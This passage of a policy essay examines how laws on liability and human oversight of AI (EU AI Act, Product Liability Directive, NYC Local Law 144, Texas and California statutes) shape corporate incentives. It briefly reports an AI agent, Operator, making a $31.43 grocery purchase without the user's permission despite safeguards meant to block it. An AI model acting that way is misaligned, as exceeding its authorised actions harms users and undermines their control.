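| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | Protects some companies that find their own violations |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Requires bias audits of some hiring software |

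### The EU AI Act's competent overseer

The EU AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need (European Commission, *Article 26*).

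These requirements come close to meaningful oversight, but they don't mention time, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications and appoints one trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the software. At five minutes per application, the recruiter would need about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks. A regulator could argue that the recruiter lacks the necessary support, but the article sets no maximum workload.

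IAPP, an association for privacy specialists, reports that companies point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight under Article 26 and assume it is enough. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, explains that such evidence might work because a regulator can see that a company appointed and trained somebody, but not whether that person can catch errors. He cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

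Article 14 of the AI Act only requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that developers may treat this as a duty to display a notice. Deployers control many of the causes, including workload and training, but the Act doesn't explicitly give them the same duty. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" should be read as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely, and that deployers should share the duty.

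Even on that reading, the duty would be hard to enforce. A single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. The right decision may also be unclear. In their example, a developer considers hiring software fair if it selects every group at a rate of at least 80 percent of the highest group's. If 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men get interviews, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is below the developer's threshold, but the employer's overseer may still judge the process fair.

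Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, object that the Act does not specify which arrangements between humans and machines are good enough. They distinguish three:

- In trivial monitoring, the human can only let the system continue or stop it.
- In an endpoint action, the system does its work and the human makes one decision at the end.
- In an involved interaction, the system repeatedly asks for human judgment, and the answers shape the result.

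They favour involved interaction because it lets the human examine the reasoning at several points. A recruiter could decide which qualifications matter before the software ranks anyone, then question unusual cases. But they recognise that this makes it harder to assign blame, because nobody may be able to tell which of the recruiter's answers led to a bad rejection. A recruiter who only clicks "approve" is easier to blame. A law that rewards clear responsibility could therefore encourage companies to choose the weaker form of oversight.

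None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A developer might therefore put off a major redesign that would make its system easier to supervise.

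The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about resources. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers should give the people responsible for managing serious risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. This applies to the developer's own risk management, so it would not give the recruiter more time.

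### Product liability for software in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The maker cannot use a contract to exclude this liability. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the maker also remains liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software. A developer therefore has a reason to keep looking for faults after a sale.

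The directive makes defects easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company doesn't comply. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies, a patient might use this second presumption against a diagnostic system whose design prevented the doctor from overriding it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

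A company can disclose only the evidence it has, so this rule doesn't help much if nobody measured the reviewers' catch rate. The AI Act's logging rules should eventually supply some of the missing evidence. But deployers may delete logs after six months unless another rule or the system's purpose requires them to be kept longer, while the directive generally gives claimants three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable.

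The directive also gives a developer less to gain from blaming a human at the deployer. Suppose a defective diagnostic system and a careless hospital doctor together cause a patient €1 million of harm. If each party owed only its own share and a court put 40 percent of the fault on the hospital, the developer would pay €600,000. Under the directive, the developer owes the patient the full €1 million. National law may let it recover some of that from the hospital, but if the hospital cannot pay, the developer bears the loss.

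However, the directive has little direct effect on deployers. A patient who sues a hospital that only uses the system must usually rely on national negligence or contract law, because the hospital is not the system's maker. A deployer can become liable as a maker if it substantially modifies the system. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is also liable, but only for harm to people, not for lost money.

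That restriction excludes many of the decisions for which the AI Act requires human oversight. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but a rejected job applicant or borrower usually suffers none of these. Jake Moffatt's loss would not count either. The directive also does not treat information as a product, so even the customer poisoned by the heater might face a dispute. The developer could argue that the agent's answer was information, and the customer could reply that the software malfunctioned.

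The directive will apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Each member state must pass its own law to implement it. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria passes a law, injured people there generally cannot use the directive itself to sue a private company.

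The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have reached deployers more directly. It would have let a court hearing a negligence claim presume that a party's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. For high-risk systems, the relevant faults included a developer's failure to design for effective oversight and a deployer's failure to monitor the system as instructed. Poor oversight could therefore have become expensive, although the injured person would still have had to prove the fault, and the company could have rebutted the presumption.

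The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and whether to replace it is now disputed. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a split among lawmakers and quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

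### Britain's protection for the person in the driving seat

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat will not be criminally responsible for how a car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is in control. A company must answer to the regulator for the car's behaviour and commits a crime if it withholds important safety information or gives false information. The car's insurer compensates accident victims under an earlier law and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

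The person may still have to take over when the car signals, but the car must give enough warning and must deal safely with the situation if the person does not respond. Once the warning period ends, the person becomes responsible for the driving. A company therefore has little to gain from an alert like Uber's, which sounded a fifth of a second before impact, and has a reason to build a clear warning and a safe automatic stop.

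The protection does not cover driver-assistance systems like the one in the Florida Tesla case. A manufacturer could keep the driver responsible by selling its system as assistance and not applying for authorisation. The Act limits this by banning marketing that could mislead drivers into thinking such a car can drive itself. No accident data can yet show whether the new division of responsibility works.

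### Defences based on autonomy or human discretion

Under California's AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused it autonomously. Baker McKenzie linked this statute to documenting responsibilities. It would prevent an argument like the one the Canadian tribunal attributed to Air Canada, but the airline lost without such a law, so AB 316 may mainly confirm what courts would have decided anyway.

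AB 316 stops a company from blaming its software, but the company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else shared the fault. The law may therefore give companies more reason to blame a contractor or customer who was supposed to supervise the software.

Employers can avoid New York City's Local Law 144 in a different way, by limiting how much they rely on a tool's score. The law requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a score meets this test only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to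 overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

An employer can therefore avoid the audit by deciding that its recruiters will treat the score as one factor among several. It might give them time to read each application, which would improve oversight, or it might just write a policy and let them follow the score anyway. Just writing the policy is cheaper, and the public cannot see which option the employer chose.

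In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13. The study cannot show how many of the others broke the law, because an employer whose report is missing may not use a covered tool or may consider its tool outside the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance."

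Nearly all the published audits reported ratios between groups' selection rates above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The audited tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The study did not observe recruiters at work, so it provides no evidence that employers who avoided an audit gave humans more control.

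Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Employers therefore had little reason to fear that the city would question their claims.

A court can refuse to treat a decision as human if a person makes it in name only. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to lenders. The lenders formally made the decisions, but the court held that producing a score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. Chiodo and colleagues argue that SCHUFA could have avoided the problem by involving people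 more deeply. Under the court's approach, a company gains less from adding someone who nearly always follows the score.

Texas rewards companies for finding their own violations. Its Responsible AI Governance Act bans certain uses of AI, such as deliberate unlawful discrimination, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through testing or feedback. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST.

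This partly offsets the incentive to avoid damaging test results, because a company has to look for problems to discover them. But following a framework can produce more paperwork without making reviewers better. The defence also applies only to cases under the Texas act, so it would not stop a customer from suing for negligence over the advice about the heater, and the customer's lawyer might still be able to use the test results.

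### The American dispute over wider liability

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and would have let the state sue them if they failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Debate has continued over whether American law should hold developers liable for more of the harm their systems cause.

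Dean Ball, a policy writer, argues for limits on liability in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He says protection from lawsuits helped American innovation in areas such as vaccines, rocket launches and social media. Software developers have escaped most liability because their products are intangible and their contracts disclaim responsibility. Ball fears that ordinary tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, could halt the industry's growth.

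He doesn't think developers can simply defend the current position. Judges built much of product liability law without a vote in any legislature, and they could extend it to AI. He considers three alternatives:

- Developers accept a specialist regulator in return for immunity or firm limits on liability.
- Companies that follow agreed best practices get a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability. Others can still sell their products, but without that protection.
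- AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use, dividing the risk between developer and deployer. In exchange, the developer is shielded from tort claims.

The effect of a safe harbour on oversight would depend on what a company had to do to qualify. If writing a policy and training staff were enough, the company would have no further legal reason to find out whether the staff catch errors. If it had to show that its reviewers caught a certain share of planted errors, the safe harbour would reward effective checking. Developers could also reward effective checking through contracts, by offering to cover more of the losses of deployers whose reviewers performed well.

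A reader replied to Ball that contracts do not solve the central problem, which is harm to people who never signed one. If a careless developer's system injures a bystander, either the developer or the bystander must bear the loss. Leaving it with the bystander is also a policy choice, and an inefficient one, because the developer could have made the system safer and the bystander could not. The reader agreed that lawsuits are expensive, but pointed out that the expense also stops injured people from suing, and that a better remedy would be to make lawsuits cheaper.

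Ball's contracts could include compensation for bystanders, and he would let lawmakers set minimum terms. But the developer and deployer would both save money by agreeing on less compensation. Ball's argument is therefore stronger than the reader's for two companies that can both assess the risk, but weaker for people outside the contract. Ball also concedes that his contracts would not suit catastrophes. He thinks liability provides little incentive to prevent them, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses.

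Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, gives an example of why a user's consent may not amount to control. A journalist logged OpenAI's agent Operator into his grocery account, and it spent $31.43 of his money on eggs without his permission, even though its safeguards were supposed to block unapproved purchases. A contract that made him responsible for supervising purchases would not have given him a chance to refuse this one.

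Haykel compares lawsuits with two alternatives, immunity in exchange for audits and transparency, and funds that compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. A fund could have paid the journalist quickly. But a fund financed by a flat fee would give developers no more reason to be careful than the state funds gave the owners of fuel tanks.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would assign responsibility for AI differently. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, and limit developers' use of contracts to escape liability. The RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI, provided the developers publish technical information about it. Professionals would then bear more of the risk.

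The RISE Act could improve oversight if the published information helped a doctor recognise the system's weaknesses. It would help little if the doctor had only two minutes per patient, or if the system made errors no doctor could detect. The AI LEAD Act would give developers a stronger reason to prevent those errors, but they might do so through automatic safeguards that don't need a doctor.

### Responsibility for humans outside the loop

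The people who supervise an AI system while it works often have less influence over it than its designers. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that companies can use the supervisor as a shield against liability, and that "humans have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems". Contracts can require consumers to supervise AI they do not understand.

The "humans outside the loop" in Tschider's title are the people who design, train, test and monitor an AI system and choose its data. Tschider wants a statute that shifts liability towards them. It would combine a regulator, a right for injured people to sue, and duties covering design, testing, governance and feedback.

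Under such a law, the hardware chain's developer could not defend itself against a claim merely by pointing to the chain's employee who had several hundred conversations to watch. The dispute would then be about whether the developer had tested the agent on safety questions and acted on reports of bad answers. The developer would have less reason to insist on a powerless reviewer and more reason to fix the agent for every customer.

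However, the chain still decides how many conversations each employee must watch. Removing the chain's liability along with the employee's could weaken supervision. Making only developers liable for catastrophes could have the same effect. A better rule would protect the employee while holding each company responsible for what it controlled.

### Directors' personal liability

Making directors personally liable might do more to get oversight funded than making reviewers liable, because directors control budgets and staffing and reviewers often don't. But Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, finds that directors' duties concerning AI are still unsettled and that judges have given very little guidance. He suggests that claims by people harmed by AI will help define those duties. For example, if courts repeatedly held companies liable for untested chatbots, a board would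 find it harder to defend ignoring the risk.

Petrin expects the law to move the other way in the longer term, towards holding the company as a whole liable, with managers' personal fault mattering little. In Canada and Britain, a company's liability often depends on finding a person who did something wrong and attributing that wrong to the company. This requirement could reward a company for removing its reviewers, since a careless reviewer gives the claimant a human wrong to prove. Petrin thinks claimants will rarely be left without such a wrong, because they can usually trace the harm to a failure in design, testing, deployment or supervision. Judging the company's conduct as a whole would still make it harder for the company to escape liability by automating the final decision.

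A lawsuit against Boeing's directors is an example of personal liability from outside AI. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety. Under the law of Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated, directors can be liable if they fail in bad faith to monitor a company's most important risks. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, not to the victims' families. The settlement also required Boeing to appoint a director with safety expertise and create an independent channel for employees to raise concerns, so the lawsuit changed supervision even though the directors did not pay.
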